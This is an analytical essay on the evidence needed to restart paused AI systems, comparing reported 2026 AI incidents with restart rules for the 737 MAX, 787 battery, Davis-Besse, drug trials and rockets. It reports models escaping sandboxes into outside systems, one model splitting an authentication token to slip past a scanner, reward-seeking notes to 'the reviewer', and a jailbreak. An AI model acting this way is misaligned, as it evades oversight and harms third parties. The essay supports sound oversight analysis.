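# Restarting a Paused AI System: What Evidence Should Be Required

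## What a pause is and how it can end

A pause stops some or all use of an AI system but leaves restart possible. The system's developer or operator, a regulator or a court can order one. A pause usually follows an incident, such as an AI program breaking into a computer without permission, or a failed evaluation (a test of what a system can do or tends to do). Someone must then decide when the system may run again, and on what evidence.

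In 2026 the largest AI developers had to answer that question several times. In June the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that models being tested had escaped their sandbox (a sealed computing environment) and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Both developers also halted parts of their own work that summer and later restarted much of it.

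Three terms recur in discussions of such cases. The original failure is the specific behaviour, or breakdown of safeguards, that led to the pause. A remedy is a change to the model, its safeguards, the environment where it runs or the organisation around it, intended to prevent that failure or contain its harm. A restart condition is a stated requirement that must be met before the paused activity may resume.

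### Withdrawal, rollback and delay

If a system is permanently withdrawn, nobody has to produce evidence for its return. A pause becomes a permanent withdrawal in practice if nobody can meet the condition for restarting the system.

A rollback replaces the faulty version with an earlier one and lets work continue. Anthropic did this in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks whose prompts mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a saved copy that predated the behaviour. It also changed the training tasks, since the old ones could have taught the model the same habits again. A rollback may leave the cause of the fault in place, and a developer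 that wants the newer version back faces the same decision as after a pause.

A delay postpones something that has not yet begun. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Some headlines called this a pause, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the word "delayed" in the essay announcing it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Without an original failure to correct, the developer can only ask whether its general standard is high enough.

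Some delayed releases are close to being pauses. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The public never had the model, so there was no public use to resume. But if a particular test result led to such a decision, releasing the model requires much the same evidence as restarting a paused one.

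### What a pause can stop

Public deployment is the most visible target of a pause. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that the government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards.

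A developer can also pause internal use, evaluation or training, and many of the recent cases are of these kinds.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause in the limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model often kept trying when it hit a barrier, whereas earlier models had stopped. In one session, a scanner blocked it because it was sending an authentication token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them at the moment of use, so the scanner did not detect the token. OpenAI, whose existing tests had not captured failures of this kind, suspended access.

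Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A contractor's test environment had an internet connection that it should not have had. Anthropic then stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards for good results. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

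The same restart question applies to a laboratory exercise as to a product with millions of users, because an unreleased model can do harm outside the laboratory and may be running with fewer restraints than a product. Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluators work with versions whose safeguards the company has reduced so that they can measure what the model can do. Those models entered systems that belonged to outsiders who had no part in the test.

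### An invented example

The real cases have few published numbers, so the following example is an invented one in which every number is available.

A company runs a software agent, a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks in the company's computer systems. Over several months, the agent acts outside its permissions in 12 of 60,000 sessions, or 0.02%. The company reviews the records and finds that all 12 failures occurred among the 240 sessions in which the agent had asked for a permission and been refused. The company pauses the agent.

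The refused permission is the trigger situation, meaning the circumstances in which the original failure occurs. Within it the failure rate is 12 out of 240, or 5%. In the other 59,760 sessions the operator found no failure at all. The two rates fit together as follows:

overall failure rate = share of sessions with a refusal × failure rate after a refusal = 0.4% × 5% = 0.02%

The first factor depends on how people use the agent and how the company sets its permissions. Only the second describes how the agent behaves when someone denies it permission. If the company granted permissions more freely, so that refusals became half as common, the overall rate would drop to 1 in 10,000. That would look like an improvement to anyone watching only the overall rate, even though the agent had not changed.

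### The rules for restarting

A remedy-based rule allows restart only when evidence shows that a remedy has corrected or contained the original failure. For the invented agent, this evidence would have to come from sessions in which the system refuses the agent a permission. The operator might show that the agent now accepts the refusal, or that a new safeguard blocks the forbidden action before it takes effect.

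OpenAI followed roughly this kind of rule with its long-running model. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to keep track of its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. Then, with these safeguards in place, it ran a replay test that recreated a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and that it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

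This evidence is relevant because it concerns the behaviour that caused the pause, but it is thin because OpenAI gives no counts and made the severity judgements itself. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model could kill on its machine, which happened to time out before it ran. OpenAI also notes that the model does not always attempt the same bad action when a session is replayed, so a clean run may be partly luck.

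A remedy-based rule can also work item by item. In April 2026, before the incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, such as tasks a model could cheat on, and reinstated each one only after a repair. Human reviewers were the weak point. Anthropic found that in some cases they had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training.

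Under a remedy-based rule, even good evidence covers only the failure already identified. It does not show whether the system has other faults, or whether the remedy works in conditions unlike those of the test. If the remedy is a barrier around the model, the model may still have the tendency that caused the failure.

A time-based rule allows restart after a set period. The simplest example is a fixed-term ban. Such a rule is attractive because nobody can dispute whether the condition has been met, but meeting it does not show that anyone used the time to change anything. If the operator of the invented agent waited 90 days and switched the same software back on, the agent should still be expected to fail in about 5% of refusals.

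Few developers have relied on time alone. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That rule governs a model's first use, not its return after a failure. OpenAI's two-week training pause was not clearly time-based either. OpenAI gave the length afterward, when it also said that during the pause it had hardened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in remarks quoted by Axios that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, and that this is different from a fixed delay. A rule can also combine a minimum period with a safety condition. Anthropic's delay of pretraining has a minimum length, and the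 company will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

A score-based rule allows restart when the system reaches a set result on a general benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Readers can compare the result with those of other models, but it doesn't show how the system behaves in the trigger situation unless the benchmark happens to include it. For example, Fable 5 had the highest score of any model on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, with 53.3% against 45.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety. Yet it was off the market three days after its release because of a hole in its safeguards. A higher score could not have given the government any information about the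 jailbreak. Nobody had offered the score as evidence of safety, and a benchmark of resistance to jailbreaks would have been more relevant.

A restart rule is score-based when it uses a general benchmark. A test that a developer builds from the original failure also produces a score, but a restart condition that uses this score belongs to a remedy-based rule, because the score concerns the failure.

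In the fourth case, which is common, nobody publishes a condition. Anthropic said that the government's letter about Fable 5 gave no specific details of the national security concern, which made it hard for anyone outside the government to say what evidence would lift the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the restrictions ended after about three weeks. Anthropic said it had worked with the government on potential cybersecurity concerns in the meantime. A statement can also sound like a condition without giving a test. In a report carried by Arab News, OpenAI said it would resume training after its September 2026 pause "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

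A pause of this kind ends when the person in charge is satisfied. That person may have excellent evidence, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do, or whether the standard was lowered as the pause grew more expensive. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and robustness of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify internally that a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. A written condition makes a lowered standard visible, although the market pressure remains.

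### Why the evidence must concern the failure, and why that is hard

The argument for remedy-based rules is that a pause responds to a particular failure, and the reason for the pause goes away when that failure stops happening or can no longer do serious harm. Time can pass and general scores can rise without either happening, so evidence for ending the pause must be about that failure.

Such evidence is therefore necessary, but it may not be sufficient. A remedy can introduce a new fault, and investigators can find a wider problem than the one they set out to examine. After investigating its evaluation incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Correcting one wrong setting would have fixed the immediate cause but left Anthropic still relying on that layer.

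The most serious objection is that a remedy can be impossible to prove. Anthropic argued in June that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly robust to jailbreaks. If that is right, requiring that nobody can get past Fable 5's safeguards would have kept the model off the market indefinitely. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic had judged the version without those safeguards too dangerous for public release, so if the safeguards are easy to get past, the danger returns with the model. Both points can be true, in which case it is more useful to ask how much effort a bypass takes and what it gives the attacker.

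Failures in a model's own behaviour are harder to deal with because a developer may not be able to detect them reliably. In its later assessment of the evaluation incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules, but it still says that finding the most worrying behaviours before release is challenging. If a model passes the new tests, that is some evidence that the problem has been fixed, but testing before release missed the problem the first time.

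Meanwhile, the pause has drawbacks. Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says US Has Lifted Fable 5 AI Model Ban*. Safety research also suffers, since halting cybersecurity evaluations stops the measurements that show how dangerous a model is. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the work that had to move to more secure systems before it could continue included safety and alignment work. Amodei raises a competitive concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He is arguing against a halt to AI development as a whole, which is much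 broader than suspending one system after one failure, but a developer that must suspend its leading model will feel some of the same pressure.

These are good reasons not to demand certainty, but weaker reasons to use a waiting period or a benchmark score instead, because neither makes an uncertain fix more certain. They support a condition that can be met, which accepts containment where a fix is out of reach, states how much remaining failure is tolerable, and lets some uses resume before others. OpenAI took a similar staged approach when it moved its safety and alignment work to the new systems first. The operator of the invented agent could let it keep sorting the mail but keep it away from payroll and customer records while the operator gathers evidence on refused permissions.

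## What aviation, nuclear power, drug trials and spaceflight require before a restart

Regulators of aircraft, reactors, medicines and rockets have ended many pauses and written down how they do it. Their cases depend on whether a fix corrects the cause of a failure, so that it doesn't happen, or contains the effects, so that it can happen without doing serious harm. With the invented software agent, training it to accept a refusal would correct the cause, and a filter on forbidden actions would contain the effects.

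Whether regulators require the cause of a fault to be found or accept containment matters most when nobody knows the cause. Containment can end a pause that might otherwise last years while investigators search, but it leaves the fault in place. Regulators have set different requirements, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done so even for two aircraft from the same manufacturer.

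### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2020

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both accidents, a false reading from one sensor activated software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down.

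Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX has larger engines, mounted further forward, than earlier 737s. In some unusual manoeuvres, the engines made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS compensates by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is high. The original version took that angle from a single sensor. If the sensor was stuck on a high reading, MCAS lowered the nose and the pilot corrected with an electric switch. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, which lowered the nose again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its position, so the commands added up until the crew could no longer counter them with the control column alone.

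The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to owners and operators, requiring crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved when it shouldn't. The agency called this an interim measure and told Boeing to work on the software. The second crash came four months later. Satellite tracking data and wreckage then suggested a link between the accidents, and the FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019.

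The FAA's account of the review (2020) lists seven safety issues that Boeing or the operators had to resolve. Three concerned MCAS directly. The new version compares readings from two sensors and does not act on them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it stops before the stabiliser moves too far for the pilot to control the aircraft with the column. Boeing also had to ensure that the warning for disagreeing sensors worked on every aircraft, because it had previously worked only if the airline chose an optional display.

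Beyond the changes to MCAS, Boeing wrote or revised eight cockpit procedures, and every US airline pilot had to complete special training before flying the MAX again. Indonesian investigators had found that a repair shop miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, so the manufacturer added an independent final check to the sensor's repair manual. Operators also had to test both sensors on each aircraft.

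The FAA required both the sensor comparison, to correct the cause of the false activations, and the limit on stabiliser movement, to contain the effect if one happened anyway. It also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carried out an emergency procedure, although its own November 2018 directive had relied on crews doing so.

One of the seven issues did not come from either accident. While reviewing the whole system, Boeing and the FAA found that a very rare fault in a flight control computer could also move the stabiliser, and that pilots would have to respond promptly. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops such commands. It also reported that some wiring broke the FAA's separation rules, and rerouted it. Looking only for the original failure would have missed both faults.

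The FAA sometimes lets approved Boeing employees make compliance decisions on its behalf, but it made all of those decisions itself for the MAX changes. More than 40 FAA staff spent over 60,000 hours on the work, which included about 50 hours of the agency's own flight and simulator tests and analysis of more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests. Boeing therefore produced nearly all the test data, and the FAA mainly checked it. A board of technical experts who had not worked on the original certification reviewed the proposed fixes, and airline crews from several countries tested the new procedures and training.

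The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, but operators still had to complete repairs and training before their aircraft could return to service (FAA, *737 MAX Timeline*, 2020). FAA inspectors also reviewed each newly built MAX. Authorities in other countries made their own decisions about aircraft registered there.

Ethiopian investigators had not finished their work when the order ended, so the FAA relied on their preliminary and interim reports. It left airline maintenance practices and the effectiveness of pilot training to other organisations. Even with a fault that engineers could trace to particular rules in the software, the FAA left some questions about the accidents open. But it kept the order in place until it could explain how the design had contributed and show that the new design would behave differently.

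### The Boeing 787 battery, 2013

On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. The FAA issued an emergency directive the same day. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2013) required operators to modify the battery system, or take other action, before further flight, using a method that the head of the agency's Seattle certification office approved. The directive didn't specify a modification because nobody had designed one. The FAA (2013) said in a public statement that operators had to demonstrate that the batteries were safe.

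Each battery had eight lithium-ion cells. A damaged cell can go into thermal runaway, an uncontrollable rise in temperature and pressure, and the heat can spread to the cells next to it. In April neither the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) nor the Japan Transport Safety Board had determined why the cells had failed. The FAA (2013) acknowledged as much in the directive that let the aircraft fly again. Boeing and the agency had instead reviewed all the potential causes and agreed on three layers of protection:

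- To make a cell less likely to fail, Boeing isolated each cell electrically, fitted locking nuts to the terminals, improved drainage, narrowed the operating voltage and changed how the battery was made and tested.
- To stop heat spreading from one cell to the next, it added insulation between the cells and vents in the battery case.
- To protect the aircraft if the battery failed anyway, it put the case in a sealed steel enclosure, with a titanium duct leading outside. A metal disc bursts under pressure and lets hot gas escape through the duct.

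The enclosure made it reasonable to fly without knowing the cause. Better drainage helps only if moisture was to blame, and locking nuts help only if a loose terminal was. The vented steel enclosure should protect the aircraft whatever starts the fire, provided the fire is no worse than its designers planned for.

The FAA approved Boeing's plan on 12 March and the finished modifications on 19 April, after its specialists watched tests and reviewed the analysis. The new directive took effect on 26 April, 100 days after the grounding. Ethiopian Airlines resumed service the next day, according to AINonline (2014). The FAA said that the grounding had been a significant economic burden and that it wanted the aircraft back in service as soon as possible.

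The investigations took much longer. The Japanese board finished in September 2014 without finding a definitive cause. The US report, NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, followed in November. It attributes the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one cell, which set off the others, and faults Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of such a short circuit. If the FAA had required a confirmed cause, the grounding would have lasted until at least late 2014, and it might never have ended if the FAA had relied on the Japanese findings.

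The FAA had good reason to distrust the evidence that had first put the battery on the aircraft. According to NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent (burst open and release gas) about once in 10 million flight hours. When the second battery failed, the whole 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. On Boeing's estimate, the number of ventings to expect by then was:

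52,000 flight hours ÷ 10,000,000 flight hours per venting = 0.0052

Two incidents had occurred. If the estimate had been right and the incidents unrelated, the chance of two or more would have been about 1 in 74,000.

Boeing had derived the figure from about 14,000 industrial cells that had never failed, and the supplier's analysis did not examine whether those cells worked under similar conditions. To assess the effects of a short circuit, Boeing relied on a single test in which the supplier drove a nail through one cell. Smoke came out, but the other cells did not vent. The test battery was a pre-production version with no connection to ground. When investigators later repeated the nail test in Japan, the Japan Transport Safety Board (2014) reported thermal runaway only when the aircraft's ground wire was attached. The NTSB recommended that future tests replicate the battery's installation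 on the aircraft and use the conditions that produce the most severe outcome.

On 14 January 2014, less than nine months after flights resumed, a real battery failure tested the new protections. A technician in the cockpit of a parked Japan Airlines 787 at Narita saw white smoke. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) found that one of the main battery's eight cells had overheated and burst. The cell beside it showed heat damage, but it and the other six still worked. Electrolyte had spilled inside the enclosure, while the equipment around it was clean and undamaged. The battery still gave 27 volts against a nominal 31, which the bureau considered enough for continued flight.

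In each of the previous year's incidents, all eight cells had suffered heat damage. At Narita, the protections meant to stop the spread and protect the aircraft worked, but the one meant to prevent a cell from overheating failed. The bureau's investigators took cells apart in Japan and the United States and examined metal particles, wrinkled foil and a possible lithium deposit, but could not isolate the cause. The bureau accepted that the aircraft was safe but asked Boeing to keep investigating potential causes and to improve the battery.

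The Narita failure is good evidence for containment, though it was a single event on a parked aircraft. Only one of the eight cells failed, so the enclosure was not tested against a fire involving all of them. The event also showed that an operator that depends on containment has to keep recording harmless failures, because each one is a sign that the cause is still there.

The FAA decided to resume flights in both the MAX and 787 cases, while the accident investigators supplied findings. Deborah Hersman, then chair of the NTSB, said the 787 decision was the FAA's, in remarks reported by Air Cargo Next.

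### Davis-Besse and the nuclear restart checklist

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a written procedure, Chapter 0350 of its inspection manual, for reactors that shut down because of serious performance problems. The current version, *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (NRC, 2023), sets conditions for placing a plant under the procedure and assigns duties to the regional administrator, senior headquarters officials and a special oversight panel. A December 2006 edition of the manual (NRC, 2006) lists among the chapter's aims a plan for the actions necessary to approve restart and an objective basis for returning the plant to ordinary oversight.

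The NRC used Chapter 0350 at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 the agency considered ordering the plant to shut down by the end of December so that inspectors could check the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel for cracks. It let the plant run until 16 February 2002 instead. In March, workers repairing a nozzle found that boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten a cavity through the vessel's thick steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the pressure there.

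FirstEnergy could replace the lid, and it brought one in from an unfinished plant in Michigan. The NRC wanted much more than a new lid. In April 2002 it placed the plant under Chapter 0350, and in August the oversight panel issued a restart checklist. The checklist covered:

- the root causes, both of the corrosion and of the organisational failures that had let it continue;
- the lid, the containment building and other safety equipment that might have suffered similar damage;
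- the company's programmes for correcting faults, controlling corrosion, monitoring leaks and auditing its own work, and the accuracy of the records it sent to the NRC;
- the performance of managers and staff, and whether the measures to improve it had worked;
- the readiness of the plant and its operators to restart, along with outstanding licensing questions and promises to the agency.

The management items were directly related to the damage. Acid deposits had been visible on the lid for years, and FirstEnergy had left them there. The company concluded in its own analysis that its managers had put production ahead of safety. If it had replaced only the lid, the same managers might have let the next leak continue too.

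The wider search also found equipment problems unrelated to the lid. After a pipe break, debris could have blocked the sump that collects water for emergency cooling or damaged the high-pressure pumps. The sump problem had to be fixed and the pumps modified before the plant could run.

Management is harder to inspect than steel because the NRC had to rely on interviews, staff surveys and observation of people at work, which leave more room for judgement than a pressure test. An NRC inspection in December 2003 found weaknesses in how operators ran the plant. The agency inspected it again before approving the restart on 8 March 2004, just over two years after the reactor was shut down. It still required independent assessments of operations, engineering, the correction of faults and safety culture every year for five years.

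Later events justified the item on accurate records. In January 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear company agreed to pay $28 million to settle a federal criminal case over misleading statements to the NRC about the condition of the lid. When the operator supplies the evidence for a restart, its honesty matters as much as the tests. If it misled its regulator before the failure, the regulator has reason to verify more of the evidence itself.

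NRC's *Oversight of Operating Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition with Performance Problems* (2001), issued a year before workers found the cavity at Davis-Besse, listed keeping a record of the issues resolved before restart as one of its purposes. The Davis-Besse panel closed the checklist items one by one and discussed its progress at public meetings, so outsiders could see which questions remained open.

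### Clinical holds in drug trials

A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that delays or suspends a drug trial. The rules are in section 312.42 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The grounds for a hold include exposing people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, and a failure by the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) to supply enough information to judge the risk. When the FDA puts a running trial on hold, the sponsor may not give the drug to new participants. It should also take existing participants off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

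The FDA has to explain the hold in writing within 30 days, which gives the sponsor a list of deficiencies to answer. The trial may resume when the sponsor corrects them or "otherwise satisfies the agency" that it can proceed. The second option is useful when the original suspicion was wrong, because the sponsor can show that the drug did not cause the harm and leave the trial unchanged.

When the sponsor sends a complete response and asks for the hold to end, the FDA has 30 days to lift or maintain the hold and give its reasons. If the agency misses the deadline, the trial stays stopped, because the regulation bars the sponsor from proceeding until the FDA has told it that the hold is over.

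Under section 312.40, a sponsor that applies to begin testing a new drug in people may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a hold. After a hold, however, the sponsor may not restart the trial just because the FDA has not replied. A hold means that the FDA has already identified a reason for concern, and a trial should not restart because an overworked office missed a deadline. The deadline still gives sponsors some protection, because the FDA would break its own rule if it ignored a complete answer indefinitely.

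The rule does not guarantee that an accepted explanation is correct. On 7 July 2016 Juno Therapeutics announced a hold on a trial of JCAR015, a leukaemia treatment made from patients' own immune cells, after three patients had died following swelling of the brain. Juno suspected fludarabine, a chemotherapy drug it had recently added to the preparation for treatment, and proposed to continue without it. On 12 July the company announced that the hold had ended. In November two more patients died after brain swelling, although neither had received fludarabine. Juno stopped the trial and in March 2017 abandoned the treatment.

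Juno's theory that fludarabine caused the deaths was plausible because they followed its addition to the chemotherapy, but that timing was weak evidence. Removing the drug would not protect patients if the theory was wrong, whereas the 787's battery enclosure offered protection even if engineers were wrong about the cause. Doctors could watch JCAR015 patients closely, but they had no reliable way to stop the brain swelling once it began.

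### Falcon 9 and the two routes back to launch

The FAA licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States. After a mishap, it normally requires the launch company to investigate under FAA oversight. Launches may resume once the FAA accepts the company's final report and corrective actions. The company can also ask the FAA for a public safety determination. If the FAA finds that the mishap did not put the public at risk, launches may resume while the investigation continues, provided that the company meets the other terms of its licence.

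SpaceX took the second route in July 2024. On 11 July the upper stage of a Falcon 9 rocket leaked liquid oxygen after launch from California. Its engine failed during an attempted restart, and the rocket released its 20 Starlink communications satellites in an orbit too low for them to survive. SpaceX asked for a public safety determination on 15 July and received one on 25 July. Falcon 9 flew again on 27 July.

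SpaceX had by then traced the leak to a cracked line to a pressure sensor. It blamed engine vibration and a loose clamp, and removed the line and the sensor from the next rockets. The FAA could make its determination without accepting this explanation, because the failure had posed no danger to the public, meaning people with no part in the launch. The loss of twenty satellites was expensive for their owner, but protecting them is not a purpose of FAA licensing.

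This route can be fast because it addresses only the danger to others, not the machine's reliability. It would be a poor model where the two cannot be separated. A passenger aircraft that cannot stay in the air, for example, endangers the people inside it. The determination also covers only the mishap that prompted it. The FAA grounded Falcon 9 again in August, after a booster fell over on landing, and in September, after an upper stage came down outside its planned area.

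### The Space Shuttle's return to flight in 2005

NASA both operated the Space Shuttle and decided when to fly it. On 16 January 2003, foam insulation broke off the external fuel tank during the launch of Columbia and struck the left wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing as the shuttle returned on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations and said NASA should complete 15 of them before flying again. Those 15 included stopping the shuttle's external tank from shedding debris, making the shuttle better able to survive an impact, and giving crews a way to inspect and repair damage in orbit. The board also found that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam debris had.

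In the summer of 2005, an outside task group concluded that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations and only partly met the other three, on debris, impact resistance, and inspection and repair. NASA's leaders decided the remaining risk was acceptable. They had redesigned the part of the tank that had shed the foam, given crews a boom with cameras and lasers to examine the shuttle in orbit, and made plans for astronauts to shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle could not safely return.

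Discovery launched on 26 July 2005. About two minutes later, a piece of foam weighing roughly 0.4 kg came off a different part of the tank and missed the shuttle. NASA suspended flights the next day, and the shuttle did not fly again until 4 July 2006, after engineers had removed the section that shed the foam.

The part NASA redesigned did not repeat the Columbia failure, but the problem extended beyond that part. Engineers had considered removing the other section before the launch and had kept it. The three unmet recommendations had addressed the right problem, and NASA's decision to fly without meeting them turned out to be less safe than it had looked.

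It is harder to say that NASA should have refused to launch. The board called for a programme to eliminate all debris from the tank, and NASA never achieved that in the shuttle's remaining years. A strict reading might have ended the shuttle programme. But an operator that decides it cannot meet a restart condition should say so and justify a replacement before it restarts. NASA's shortfall was on record because an outside group had measured it, which made the argument after the flight much easier to settle.

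### How the regimes compare

Time has a formal role in only two of these cases. The FDA has a deadline for answering a sponsor, and Davis-Besse had a period of outside assessments after it restarted. None of the pauses ended simply because time had passed, as a trading halt on a stock exchange can.

| Case | Cause required? | Containment accepted? | Who decided | Role for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
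| 737 MAX, 2019–2020 | Yes, as far as the design contributed; one accident investigation was still open | Yes, but together with a corrected cause | FAA for the United States; other authorities for their own fleets | None |
| 787 battery, 2013 | No; changes had to address the potential causes | Yes, and the restart depended on it | FAA for the United States; other authorities for their own fleets | None |
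| Davis-Besse, 2002–2004 | Yes, for the corrosion and for the management failures | Not as a substitute for repair | NRC, advised by its oversight panel | Independent assessments for five years after restart |
| Clinical hold | Not always; the sponsor must correct the stated deficiencies or otherwise satisfy the FDA | Possible if the FDA is satisfied | FDA | 30 days for the FDA to reply; no automatic release |
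| Falcon 9, July 2024 | No, under the public safety route | Not needed if the mishap posed no public risk | FAA | None |
| Space Shuttle, 2005 | Yes, and investigators had found it | Yes, in part, through inspection and shelter in orbit | NASA, after an outside assessment | None |

The regimes also differ in how much review they require beyond the original failure. The public safety route for rockets requires the least. The MAX review also covered related flight controls, and the Davis-Besse checklist covered the company itself. These wider reviews took much longer, but they revealed faults that nobody had known about at the start.

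### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Engineers wrote the rules that made MCAS reset itself, so they could find those rules and change them. A trained AI model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and researchers usually cannot say which of them produce a particular action. If a model stops misbehaving after further training, its developer may not know whether the tendency has gone or only appears less often in tests. The developer may also be unable to reproduce the failure on demand, as OpenAI found when it replayed sessions with its long-running model.

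An AI developer may be unable to meet a restart condition that requires a confirmed cause, as the FAA more or less did for the 737 MAX. The 787 is a closer precedent. Investigators had the failed battery but still could not determine what started the failure, so the FAA accepted measures against each potential cause, together with a barrier designed to work whatever the cause.

Even that precedent should be applied with care, because a capable model can look for gaps in its containment and a battery cannot. After a scanner blocked it, the OpenAI model got past by splitting up an authentication token. Engineers can test a steel box against the hottest fire they expect and rely on the result for years, but a barrier around a capable model has to withstand attempts that its designers may not have thought of.

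Models also change faster than aircraft or reactors. The MAX that returned after 20 months was the aircraft investigators had studied, with a set of documented modifications. An AI developer may retrain or replace a model several times in that period, and evidence about one version may not hold for the next. The 787 directive identified the affected aircraft through a numbered Boeing bulletin. An AI restart decision would need to identify the model version and its safeguards at least as specifically, and the developer would have to repeat some tests when either changed.

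AI developers have an advantage because they can put a model through the trigger situation thousands of times before restoring access. Juno could not test its theory about fludarabine without treating more patients, and NASA could not fully test its tank without launching it. The test runs are useful only if the test environment is properly sealed and the model behaves there as it would in real use.

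## What AI laws, regulators and company policies say about lifting a pause

Most of the laws and policies that can be used to stop an AI system contain no procedure for restarting it. Authorities and developers have worked out the terms during each pause, and those terms often include both evidence and commitments.

A company can supply evidence that a change works, evidence only that it has made the change, or a promise to make it later. For example, anyone can check that a company has added an age question to its sign-up page, but finding out whether the question keeps children away requires a test.

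### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has separate rules for AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and for the general-purpose models that many of those systems run on.

Article 20 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. If a provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately "bring that system into conformity" or withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, and recall ends its use by existing customers.

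The article sets no test for the system's return, which implies that the provider may sell it again once it meets the requirements. Article 43 also requires a new conformity assessment, a formal check against those requirements, after a "substantial modification", but the provider does this check itself for most of the uses just listed. A company could therefore retrain a hiring tool that had rejected older applicants, assess the new version and resume sales without first showing anyone outside the company that it had fixed the fault.

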